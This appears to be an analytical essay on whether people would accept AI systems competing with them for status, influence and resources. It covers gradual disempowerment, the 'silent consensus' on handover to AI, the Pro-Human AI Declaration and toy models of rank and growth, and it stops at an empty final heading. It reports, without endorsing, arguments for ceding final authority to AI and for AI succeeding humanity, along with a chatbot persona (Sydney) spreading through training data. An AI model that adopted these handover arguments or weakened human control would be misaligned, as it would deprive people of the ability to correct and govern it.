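# Would people accept AI systems that compete with them for status, influence and resources?

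## What it means for AI systems to compete with people

An AI system competes with people when it gains something they wanted for themselves, such as a reputation, a say in decisions, a job or money. Writers have wondered since the nineteenth century whether people would accept machines that did this, and by the end of 2026 there are real cases to consider. In September, groups of AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, while researchers at the AI company OpenAI passed ideas between the groups, according to TechSpot. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, used its Claude system to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the spacing of the prime numbers that had gone unproved for about 160 years.

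### Status, influence and resources

Sociologists distinguish between wealth, power and status as things that people compete for. Markus and Ridgeway (2022), in *The Significance of Status*, take this division from Max Weber. Wealth is the possession of things that can change hands, power comes from control over positions in organisations, and status is inequality in the "esteem, honor, and respect" that people receive. People who have one often have the others, but a retired judge may be highly esteemed and have no power, and a lottery winner may have money without power or status.

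The definitions need slight changes to apply to AI. Status is a person's or group's rank in the esteem of others. Influence is the ability to shape collective decisions, whether through office, advice, persuasion or ownership. This is broader than Weber's concept of power, because an AI system can sway a decision without holding any position. Resources are money, property, jobs, energy, computing power and anything else people can own or use up.

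The Riemann proof is a case of competition for status, which can hurt people even if they don't lose their salaries. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) points out that mathematicians have traditionally earned their standing by producing new mathematics, and that this may stop being the hard part. Yates, who is a mathematician, compares the news to waking up and finding that a mountain he had always seen from his bedroom window had gone.

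The same proof also put a resource at stake, the $1 million that the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered for a solution since 2000. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to pay (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). Two days later, *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of a report in The Decoder, said that the institute was withholding the money until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. A computer has already checked every step, but the people who control the reward also require human understanding, which could take a while because the proof runs to 17 million lines of code.

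The clearest example of AI systems competing with people for influence is still a forecast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that AI systems would become the principal investigators of research projects, choosing the experiments and directing the staff. "They'll be ordering humans", he said (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*).

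Economic growth can ease competition over resources, but it does much less to ease competition over status. Status is a positional good, meaning that its value depends on how much of it one has compared with others. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, remark in passing that the pleasure people take in relative status is "structurally scarce". The address *Why Status Matters for Inequality* argues that status motivates people as strongly as money and power do, and that shared beliefs about which group is "better" bring material advantages to that group. The address concerns human groups, so applying its claims to AI is a guess. If they do apply, generous payments to displaced workers could leave much of their grievance unresolved.

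### Owner's instrument or independent claimant

So far the gains have gone to people. When OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, it said it did not intend to claim the million-dollar prize for the problem, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Whether to pursue the prize was OpenAI's decision, and the agents that found the proof had no part in it. In the Riemann case, the institute is deciding whether to pay a human mathematician.

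An AI rival is any AI system that gains status, influence or resources that people wanted. It can act as a tool for its owner, so that the gain goes to a person, a company or a government, or it can act independently and keep the gain to use for its own purposes.

People who object to an AI tool may really be objecting to its owner. Suppose a translator loses her clients to an AI service. The company that sells the service now has her work, and her former clients keep the savings. She may be objecting to the company's profits, in which case a tax, a union agreement or a share in the business might satisfy her. One way to find out is to ask whether she would still object if a cooperative of translators owned the same system. If she wouldn't, her objection is to the owner. But she might still object because she thinks a person ought to translate poems or court testimony, and a change of owner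 wouldn't resolve that. Researchers can't distinguish these two objections with a survey question that asks only whether AI should do translation.

No AI system can yet make legal claims of its own, because none has legal personhood (the capacity to hold rights and duties), as companies do. Shulman and Bostrom explain why AI systems with such claims would raise a different problem. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income, and digital minds (AI systems with mental lives of their own) have as good a claim to it as humans do. Digital minds can be copied quickly and may cost little to run. As their number grew, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to live, though it might still keep a digital mind running. Equal votes would similarly leave humans with a shrinking share of the vote. There would be no owner to tax or bargain with, because the claim rests on the AI's own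 interests.

The two capacities can be hard to tell apart. A company might legally own a trading system while its directors sign whatever the system puts in front of them. The system is an instrument in law, but its role in practice is less clear.

### Four degrees of acceptance

"Would people accept it?" has no single answer, because there are several things to accept. Suppose a city council buys an AI system to help run its buses. The council could go as far as any of these:

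1. Tolerating AI in a role. The system recommends which routes to cut. Councillors read the recommendation, argue about it and vote.
2. Delegating decisions to it. The system sets routes and timetables within a budget, and the council steps in only when something goes wrong.
3. Granting it legal standing. The system holds a contract in its own name. If the council breaks the contract, the system can sue, and it may win.
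4. Ceding final authority to it. The system's decisions stand whatever the council, the courts or the voters think of them.

Even at the first degree, the planning officers who used to advise the council lose influence, the licence fee may come out of their salaries, and they will lose some esteem if the AI system makes a run of good recommendations. The degrees differ mainly in how hard they are to reverse. An ordinary vote can undo the first two, while undoing the third may need a judge's agreement. The fourth leaves nobody with the authority to undo it, and when such a transfer of final decision-making from people to AI systems lasts, it amounts to a handover.

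A council could drift most of the way to the fourth degree while its written rules still described the second. For example, a council that has dismissed its transport planners may still have the right to overrule the system but employ nobody who can judge when to do so. Researchers call the general pattern gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any single decision or seizure of power.

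People also need not accept the degrees in order. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of American adults in which 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI able to have feelings or experiences, and 69% supported banning it. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which participants rejected most of the eleven AI rights put to them, including the right to enter contracts, but accepted protection from cruel treatment. So a person might want the law to protect an AI system from abuse and still not want it to make even minor public decisions, such as setting a bus timetable.

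### Prediction and judgement

Whether people will accept AI rivals is a separate question from whether they should, but people who discuss the subject often confuse the two. According to Mills, some Anthropic staff expect people to safely give up authority to AI systems far cleverer than themselves, and think this would be right in many cases. (Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.) A reader could agree with the staff's forecast but not their recommendation, or the reverse. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, distinguished the two when he told Mills that the expectation is very common among people who work on AI safety: "People don't always think it's good. Some people do."

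In this forecast, accepting an AI system means not acting to remove it. Someone who complains about a system for years but never does anything to remove it has accepted it in this sense, even if the complaints are justified. Polls, experiments and history can help predict what people will do, but whether a handover to AI systems would be fair or wise is a separate question.

The two do affect each other. If building a certain kind of AI would start a war, that is a strong reason not to build it. Forecasts can also change what they describe. Anthis and colleagues note that publishing poll results can change how people vote.

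### Where the question came from

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a short letter by Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". Writing four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, Butler argued that people were breeding their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He was almost cheerful about this at first. Machines would treat people kindly, he wrote, since they would need people to feed and repair them, and the interests of the two were "inseparable". Later in the letter he called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were already "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". It is hard to know how much of this he meant. In a letter to Charles Darwin (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*), he explained that the related chapter on machines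 in his novel *Erewhon* only showed how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, foresaw a world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He attributed this to a "tide of cultural change", which leaves little room for anyone to consent or object. His later book *Robot* discusses how people would live afterwards, and his *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* promises arrangements for a comfortable human existence in a fully automated economy.

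In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that ultra-intelligent machines would become the main issue in global politics. In *The Artilect War*, he forecast a war between humans over whether to build them. "Cosmists" want to build godlike machines, "Terrans" want to prevent it, and "Cyborgs" want to turn themselves into such machines. Terrans strike first, because if they wait the machines will be too strong to resist, and billions die. He got the death toll by extending a curve of war deaths that begins with Napoleon, so it is not based on any evidence about AI. De Garis also asked his lecture audiences to vote on whether humanity should build the machines despite the risk of extinction, and they usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60. These people had just heard a talk on the subject, and he asked them what humanity should do, which is a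 different question from what they would tolerate.

Shulman and Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, added that if digital minds can benefit more than humans from the same resources, many ordinary moral views give those minds a strong claim to them. Shulman and Bostrom look for a compromise under which both humans and digital minds do well.

### Three views and what divides them

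Present-day opinion falls roughly into three camps, all anticipated in Butler's letter. The first holds that people will refuse to accept AI rivals because they threaten livelihoods and status, and will respond with bans, boycotts and perhaps violence. The second holds that people will yield without deciding to, because each replacement is convenient and no single one seems worth fighting over. The third holds that people can negotiate acceptance, giving AI systems a role in exchange for guarantees for humans. The main difficulty with this third view is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it later.

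The camps disagree about five matters of fact, one of which is how firm people's stated opposition is. Someone who tells a pollster that she would ban smarter-than-human AI may have held that view for years or formed it while reading the question.

Forms of competition also differ in what makes people feel threatened. Psychologists distinguish a realistic threat, the perception that another group endangers one's safety, job or resources, from an identity threat (also called a symbolic threat), the perception that it endangers what makes one's own group distinct or valued. Compensation could help a good deal with realistic threats, but it is harder to see how it could help with identity threats.

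People's behaviour may not follow their stated opinions. Anthis and colleagues give the example of privacy, which people say they care about but do little to protect online. This favours the second view. But Anthis and colleagues also observe that many people who never recycled by choice vote for compulsory recycling, so heavy use of AI products is weak evidence that users would vote against restricting those products.

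The fourth disagreement is over whether elites will side with the public. Elites are people with unusual power over decisions, such as legislators, executives, religious leaders, leading researchers and the heads of AI companies. Some stand to gain a great deal from AI rivals, while others could lose their positions to them. A public hostile to AI rivals will find it much harder to get its way without allies among the elites.

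The last topic is whether earlier holders of power in the historical record gave way to newcomers peacefully, under pressure or only after defeat. Unlike AI systems, those newcomers were all human and could not be copied quickly.

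## The case that people will refuse AI rivals

People who expect refusal make three main arguments: economic growth cannot restore lost rank, people want to govern themselves even if something else would govern them better, and only humans can vote.

### Rank and growth

The economist Fred Hirsch, in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, argued that no amount of growth could satisfy the desire for distinction or for leadership positions. Once people are fed and housed, they start to want things that only a few can have. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, interprets Hirsch's positional goods as scarce things whose supply is fixed, or nearly so, such as Old Master paintings, unspoilt land and senior jobs. When more people want the senior jobs, employers ask for more qualifications, and applicants spend extra years studying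 for the same number of posts. Splitting a post between two people doesn't help much, because Hirsch thought people enjoy shared leadership less than leading alone. He expected political trouble because people had less reason to fight over shares while growth was making everyone better off, but competition for fixed goods threatened to "displace Smithian harmony by Hobbesian strife".

Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, calls goods that people judge mainly by comparison "positional". *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) describes a choice between two worlds. In one, you have a 4,000-square-foot house and everyone else has 6,000 square feet. In the other, you have 3,000 and everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. But when the choice is about holidays, most would rather have four weeks when others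 get six than two weeks when others get one, so rank matters much more for some goods than for others. Rank also seems to affect what people do. Frank cites a study by Neumark and Postlewaite, who found that a woman was 16 to 25 percent more likely to look for paid work if her sister's husband earned more than her own husband.

### An illustration

The example below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

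satisfaction = ln(income) + w × (share of all agents ranked below that person)

The natural logarithm, ln, makes every doubling of income add the same amount to satisfaction, and w is the weight the person puts on rank. Take someone in the middle of a group of 100, with 50 people below them. AI doubles everyone's income, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the person's satisfaction. But 100 AI systems also enter the ranking above every human. The person still has 50 people below them, but now out of 200 agents, so the share below them falls from 0.50 to 0.25, which subtracts 0.25w from their satisfaction. The person is worse off overall if w is greater than 0.69/0.25, or about 2.8.

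People near the top lose more. Someone with 90 people below them falls from 0.90 to 0.45, and is worse off once w passes about 1.5. Someone with ten people below them loses 0.05, and is better off unless w is about 14 or more. If the formula is roughly right, AI rivals may anger managers and professionals more than they anger the poor.

We can work out w from published estimates. Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010), in *Money and Happiness*, used nearly the same measure of rank (the share of a comparison group who earn less than you) on seven years of British survey data. For changes within the same person over time, the coefficient was 0.06 for rank and 0.02 for log income, which implies a w of about 3, just over the threshold. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, analysed more than 90,000 people in 109 countries and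 got about 0.97 for rank and 0.07 for income, which implies a w of about 14. At that weight, incomes would have to rise more than thirtyfold to make up for the fall in rank from 0.50 to 0.25.

Neither figure deserves much trust. In both studies the income coefficient was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and dividing by a number that might be zero can give almost any answer. The link between rank and well-being was also no longer statistically significant when Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues adjusted incomes for household size, although Boyce and colleagues had made a similar adjustment and still found a link. Both teams ranked people only against other people.

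The formula also implies a more favourable view of growth than Hirsch's. However many AI systems arrive, the person in the middle can lose at most 0.50 of share, while income has no upper limit. If w is 3, incomes four and a half times as high would make up for even that loss, but if w is 14, incomes would have to rise more than a thousandfold. Growth could therefore compensate people for falling in rank in principle, but whether it could in practice depends on w, which nobody has measured well.

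The evidence goes against Hirsch's prediction that rank would matter more as countries grew richer. If he were right, refusal would be more likely in a wealthy world full of AI. *On relative income and life satisfaction* (2025) tests his prediction in 101 countries and finds that relative income matters less in rich countries than in poor ones. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues also found a weaker link between rank and well-being in richer countries, and in those with the most civic engagement it was about 80% weaker. Both studies compare countries at one time, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen if AI made a single country much richer, but they suggest that w could fall as incomes rise.

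### Whom people compare themselves with

The example assumes that people count AI systems in the ranking. If people don't count them, the person in the middle still ranks above 50 out of 100, and doubling their income only makes them better off. If the AI systems enter at the bottom, the person's share rises to 0.75. The online essay *everyone can be high status in utopia* considers this last case, with artificial agents without moral worth filling the lowest ranks so that no human has to. The positional argument therefore gives people no reason to refuse AI servants.

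Frank argues that people mostly compare themselves with local rivals and care little about those who are distant in time or space. A system that proves a theorem in a company's data centre probably doesn't bother a bus driver, though it may well bother a mathematician. A system that attends your weekly meeting and gets the credit for the best idea is a local rival to everyone in the room.

The essay *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* predicts that people will come to treat AI systems as friends, partners and social competitors, because the systems will be good at whatever makes someone worth knowing. Some readers replied that this misunderstands status. One expected people to ban AI systems from human contests, much as sports separate competitors by sex and weight. Another compared a contest between humans and advanced AI to toddlers playing basketball against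 professionals, which nobody would regard as a real game.

If these readers are right, people can protect their esteem by keeping separate rankings, as chess players already do, but this wouldn't protect anything else. Tyssedal points out that people will compete for goods in fixed supply even if they care nothing about status. People want coastal land for access to the sea, and they lose it if an AI system or its owner can outbid them, regardless of whom they compare themselves with. Mathematicians could keep a humans-only prize even as universities stopped hiring them. The argument from rank seems weakest where AI systems win only admiration, and much stronger where they take the jobs and property that admiration used to bring.

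### Self-rule

Suppose an AI system has final authority over a town's buses, and they are cheaper and more punctual than they ever were under the council. A resident might still object that nobody in the town can change the routes any more. Punctuality figures won't persuade her, because she already accepts that the service is better. She thinks having a say in how the town runs is worth something in itself, apart from what the decisions achieve. Many adults feel the same about their own lives. A woman may know that her father would choose better jobs for her than she does and still want to choose them herself.

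People often drop their objections to a technology once it works well. This objection should last longer, because it doesn't depend on the technology working badly. If anything, it becomes more pressing as AI improves, since better decisions make it more tempting to hand over authority permanently.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of principles backed by unions, churches and campaign groups, contains a version of this argument. Its signatories want governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition goes beyond safety, because it would let the public turn down a system that experts had already judged safe. The signatories also call for democratic support for major changes that AI brings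 to work and civic life, and they oppose any AI development that irreversibly limits people's control over their future.

The argument from self-rule is compatible with some uses of AI. A council that lets a system set timetables, and can take the job back, is still governing itself. The Declaration likewise lets humans choose "how and whether to delegate decisions". The objection applies in full only to the fourth degree of acceptance, ceding final authority. It applies in part to a council that has drifted close to ceding it.

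For the argument to work as a forecast, people must also value self-rule enough to give something up for it. Even if the resident is right that her say has value, her neighbours might still prefer the cheaper buses. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports a poll in which 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, but respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree.

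### Votes and early action

Almost every human in the illustration falls in rank when the AI systems arrive. If rank matters enough to people, a large majority would gain from keeping the AI systems out, and the AI systems have no votes to oppose them. The majority would also do better to act early, while an ordinary vote is still enough to reverse course. In de Garis's forecast, the opponents of godlike machines start a war for much the same reason, but voters who still control the legislature can pass a law instead.

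People who use AI every day might still vote against it, for a reason that Frank's comparison with an arms race shows. Two rival countries each buy more weapons because falling behind would be dangerous, and both end up poorer and no safer. Each would be better off if both were bound to spend less. In the same way, an employee might use an AI system only because her colleagues do, and vote for a rule that restrained all of them. But *Assume the Positional*, a critique of Frank, argues that various mechanisms already reduce the waste from such contests and that he overstates the need for government to step in. If that holds for AI as well, people may settle for private arrangements, such as firms that advertise human staff, instead of seeking a ban.

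The Declaration is the clearest attempt so far to assemble such a majority. According to Hardin, its backers drafted it at several workshops, met in New Orleans to ratify it, and launched it on 4 March 2026. It has 33 principles under five headings. The signatories want powerful AI systems to have off-switches, and they want to ban systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. They want independent reviewers to have the power to stop anyone from building a highly autonomous system when it isn't obvious that people could control it. They reject legal personhood for AI. They also want developers to be liable for defects, and executives to face criminal penalties if their systems cause catastrophic harm.

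The signatories favour "trustworthy and controllable AI tools", so they don't oppose AI as such. Their position is consistent with tolerating AI in a role and with delegation that people can take back, but they refuse to give AI legal standing or final authority. Much of their complaint is also about AI's owners. Two of the five headings, covering 13 principles, concern concentrated power and the accountability of AI companies, so better-behaved companies might satisfy some of these people.

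An unusually wide coalition supports *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The organisations behind it include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Its signatories include Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, formerly Barack Obama's national security adviser; the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and the businessman Richard Branson. Because its supporters come from both left and right, neither American party can easily dismiss the Declaration as the other side's project.

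The coalition's strength is harder to judge. Many organisations have signed, but they include a photography business and a training centre for translators. The Project Liberty Institute signed with a note that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy. People who disagree about most things can still block something together, which takes much less agreement than writing a detailed law. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, planned to spend up to $8 million on advertising for the effort, starting in five states. The campaign group Ekō is seeking a million supporters through its petition page, *Pro Human Declaration*. None of this shows that legislators will act, or that voters would punish them if they didn't.

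### People already live under superiors

Most adults take orders from managers they didn't choose, and many have lost work because of market changes that nobody voted for. If they put up with this, it isn't obvious why they would refuse an AI superior.

Frank's account of wages partly supports this objection. Within firms, pay varies less than productivity does, so the least productive workers earn more relative to what they produce than the most productive do. Frank interprets the difference as compensation for low rank, which would mean that people accept a low position if they are paid enough. But in his account people also choose among firms, and someone who hates being at the bottom of one can move to a firm with less productive workers and be near the top. People could not escape low rank this way if AI systems outranked them in every firm.

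The argument from self-rule is more vulnerable to the objection, because many people accept without protest that they have little say over their employer or the economy. A defender of the refusal view can answer that people can at least partly escape or replace these powers. Employees can resign, managers retire and sometimes a subordinate gets the job, and voters can change the laws that companies operate under. An AI system with final authority would offer none of these ways out. This answer seems fair, but it weakens the refusal view a lot, because it implies that people would tolerate an AI manager as long as someone could switch it off.

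### Past fears of machines faded

The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century, did not stop mechanisation. Fears that machines would end work have recurred since, but people have mostly got used to the machines. This record is evidence against the prediction that people will keep refusing AI rivals.

But looms never competed with weavers for promotion or status. Displaced workers, or their children, could also move into jobs that machines couldn't do. AI systems that can learn the new jobs too would remove that option, so the old pattern may be a poor guide.

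Some fears have also lasted. A reader commenting on *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* gives the example of nuclear power. He thinks it was better than most of the alternatives in the 1960s, but that the public rejected it out of disgust at radiation. He overstates this, since many countries went on building reactors. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, but it buys some nuclear electricity from France, which kept most of its own. A country that refused AI rivals at home might similarly end up buying their work from abroad.

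## The case that people will yield power without choosing to

People who hold the second view doubt the refusal view's assumption that the public will at some point get to decide whether to accept AI rivals. Power could pass to AI systems through many separate choices, each reasonable on its own, as when a company replaces its accountants, a ministry automates benefit claims, or a lonely man starts confiding in an AI companion. A handover could happen this way even if a large majority told pollsters that they opposed it.

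*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well mainly because they depend on people to function. People also steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting. But Kulveit and colleagues think the unplanned influence that comes from being needed matters more, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

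### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers have received around 60% of GDP for over a century. Most production is therefore for people who earned their money by working. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas wanted wages, and because she has wages to spend. If AI systems do her job more cheaply, the money that paid her wages goes to the systems' owners, and her wishes have less effect on what anyone produces. Strikes also lose their power when employers can replace the strikers with software.

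Kulveit and colleagues expect the change to reinforce itself. A student who thinks AI will translate better than she can by the time she graduates will study something else. That leaves fewer translators, so publishers who would have preferred a person end up using AI. Labour law also gives employers a reason to choose AI, since they owe human workers a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, while an AI system brings few such costs.

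In the milder outcome, people stay rich through shares or state payments but direct a shrinking part of the economy, and fast growth hides their loss of control. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable during a boom. The paper includes a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, workers could be doing well when they most need to object.

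### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and stories as things that compete to spread. So far, these have needed people to spread them, which has limited the harm they can do, because a belief that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could remove that limit. People accept these systems because they offer patience and affection that other people often don't, and because avoiding them gets lonelier as more conversation passes through them.

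The main example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. This is weak evidence that people are losing control of culture, because Sydney did little harm, and AI companies noticed the problem and now usually adjust their products to stop it from appearing.

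### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states expanded public education and political rights partly because they wanted capable workers and motivated soldiers. If AI companies came to provide most of the revenue, and machines did most of the policing, a government would have less reason to keep providing that education and protecting those rights. Elections could continue even if ministers were choosing among options drafted by AI systems and few citizens could understand the laws without an AI system to explain them.

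Dean Ball of OpenAI makes much the same argument in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). He writes that political power has always required many people to cooperate, and that autonomous weapons and taxes on data centres may end that requirement. He also thinks people can lose power while still voting.

The best existing comparison is with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, depend less on their citizens, and tend to be less responsive to them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so established institutions can apparently survive when a state depends somewhat less on taxpayers. Norway still needs human soldiers and officials, though, and a heavily automated state might not.

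### How each loss makes the others worse

Using one of these systems to fix a problem in another may create a new problem. Suppose most people lose their jobs to AI, and the government responds by paying everyone a generous income. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. Households can spend again, but they now depend for their income on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. A government that disliked a protest movement could threaten its members' payments.

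Protecting culture has similar drawbacks. If voters ask the state to shield them from AI persuasion, officials gain power over what citizens read. If citizens get more direct control over the state instead, the decisions go to people whose opinions AI systems have helped to form. Companies that profit from automation can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. People can lose power in these ways even if no AI system is plotting to take it.

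This part of the argument best explains why widespread opposition might fail, but it is less conclusive than it looks. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the links between the three systems are neutral about human values, so public anger could also spread through them, from culture into elections and from elections into rules for companies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related criticism that such scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress while people are losing power. Mass unemployment might well interrupt that progress, for example if voters who had lost their jobs elected a government that refused permits for new data centres.

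### The cost of refusing alone

Companies that insist on human approval for every important decision will be slower than rivals that don't, and Kulveit and colleagues expect many of the slower companies to become uncompetitive.

An example with invented numbers shows how little it helps if most companies refuse to hand decisions to AI. Ten firms start out the same size. Nine keep people in charge and grow by 3% a year. The tenth hands its decisions to AI and grows by 10%. The human-run firms' share of the industry falls from 90% to 71% after 20 years and 39% after 40. The tenth firm overtakes the other nine combined in about the thirty-fourth year, even though all nine are still in business and nobody at them has changed their mind about AI.

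A tax or licensing rule that held the tenth firm to 3% would keep the nine at 90% indefinitely. But no firm can impose such a rule on its competitors, and a country that imposed one would lose ground to other countries in the same way. The pressure may be stronger on states than on firms, because a country that falls behind could lose a war. To refuse to yield power without falling behind, firms or countries need an agreement that each expects the others to keep.

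AI companies may already be caught in this. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes a plan that appeals to many worried insiders. Under this plan, the more careful companies would build dangerous AI as fast as they can, so that they have time to make it safe before less careful ones catch up. Buterin objects that this is in practice the same as an open bid for dominance. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), claims that organisations end up hastening AI and "giving more of oneself to it" whatever their original aims.

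The invented numbers assume that the firm run by AI grows faster. If its mistakes are expensive, or if human oversight is cheap, the gap narrows or reverses. Some customers may also pay extra to deal with people. In Berruezo's interview *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"* (2026), Ball suggests that dealing with a human may become a luxury, though a luxury would keep only a few people employed. Many institutions also have no close competitors. A town council that decides slowly, for example, won't quickly lose residents to a faster council next door.

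### The "silent consensus"

In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Ball called the expectation of a handover to AI the "silent consensus". He adapted the lecture into an essay for OpenAI's website, *The Silent Consensus* (2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience that people in the AI industry have largely accepted a future in which AI surpasses human intelligence and increasingly controls companies and governing bodies. He said they don't agree that this would be good, but they "share the intuition that it is inevitable".

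In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting this attitude soon after moving to San Francisco. A man who builds AI at one of the big companies told her that permanent human disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. She noticed how casually he said it. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Teslo says that some people there want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. If she is right, opposition inside the companies is ineffective for now, but some of their staff might welcome a law that bound everyone.

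"Consensus" is probably too strong a word. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with more support inside the companies. That is one writer's estimate of support, and the number who merely expect a handover could be much higher. Some prominent insiders reject the idea, including Amodei. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike has disavowed it too, and that Boaz Barak, another researcher, wants people to stay in control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

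Ball said he despised the silent consensus, and part of his objection is that he values "human primacy". He also argued that if someone had described today's AI to believers five or ten years ago, they would have predicted much more unemployment and disempowerment than there has been. This counts against anyone who expected capable AI to displace people quickly, but less against Kulveit and colleagues, in whose model wages rise before they fall.

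The Harvard Crimson also reports that Ball conceded liberalism might have to give up many of its basic principles if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors. Opponents who make the competitive argument expect this to happen, so they and Ball agree on what evidence would show that he was wrong.

Believing that the outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. An engineer who is sure that someone else will build the system has little reason to resign. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, sees inevitability as a story that technology "prophets" promote, along with the idea that only they can keep everyone safe. Teslo thinks the belief is sincere and not "marketing hype", but it discourages the engineer from resigning in either case.

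### When AI decides better

Although yielding has so far looked like a misfortune, some people would welcome it. Their best argument is that refusing a better decision-maker leads to avoidable deaths.

In another example with invented numbers, a hospital's doctors correctly diagnose 850 of 1,000 patients with serious illnesses, while an AI system correctly diagnoses 930. Keeping the doctors in charge means 80 more wrong diagnoses. The hospital might let the AI decide but allow doctors to overrule it. If they overrule it 100 times, correctly in 30 cases and wrongly in 70, the number of correct diagnoses falls from 930 to 890, so the safeguard leads to 40 more wrong diagnoses. Relatives of misdiagnosed patients would have a strong case for abolishing it, and after a few years of such figures the hospital might well agree.

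This argument is powerful against overruling the AI case by case. It does much less to justify giving up the right to replace the whole system, because keeping that right does not harm patients while the system works well. Keeping the right usable costs money, since the hospital has to go on employing doctors who could take over. A finance director looking for savings could cut those jobs, and the hospital would then depend on the AI without anyone having decided that it should.

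The comparison also needs an agreed measure of success. A hospital can count correct diagnoses, but there is no similar way to measure what a country should aim for. The blogger Scott Alexander nonetheless extends the argument to such aims. In a passage that Teslo quotes, he writes that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it fully shared their values, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo replies that it is unclear how anyone could establish this. A good record on diagnoses or bus timetables wouldn't show that an AI fully shared people's values.

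### Succession

In a handover, people survive and AI systems govern. Some writers, including Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, go further and think it acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity altogether. Teslo cites a recent essay, *The Silicon Man*, in which Ginevra Lily Davis describes humans as an "intermediary step" whose purpose may be to create their successors. Elon Musk's interest in AI began with his opposition to the successionist views of Google's co-founder Larry Page, but he now seems to Teslo to have accepted that AI might replace humanity.

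The case for succession depends on what one thinks is worth preserving. If it is knowledge, creativity or happiness, and machines could have more of all three, then insisting on human bodies looks like prejudice. Parents, after all, hope their children will surpass them. But children don't usually need their parents to disappear, and parents choose to have them, whereas most people alive had no part in choosing AI successors. Someone can also value particular people and ways of life without believing they are the best possible.

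Succession could happen even if few people support it. Teslo says the idea doesn't seem popular even in San Francisco, though she has overheard people defend it there. But if its supporters run AI companies or design those companies' systems, they could act on it without persuading the public.

### Whether yielding counts as acceptance

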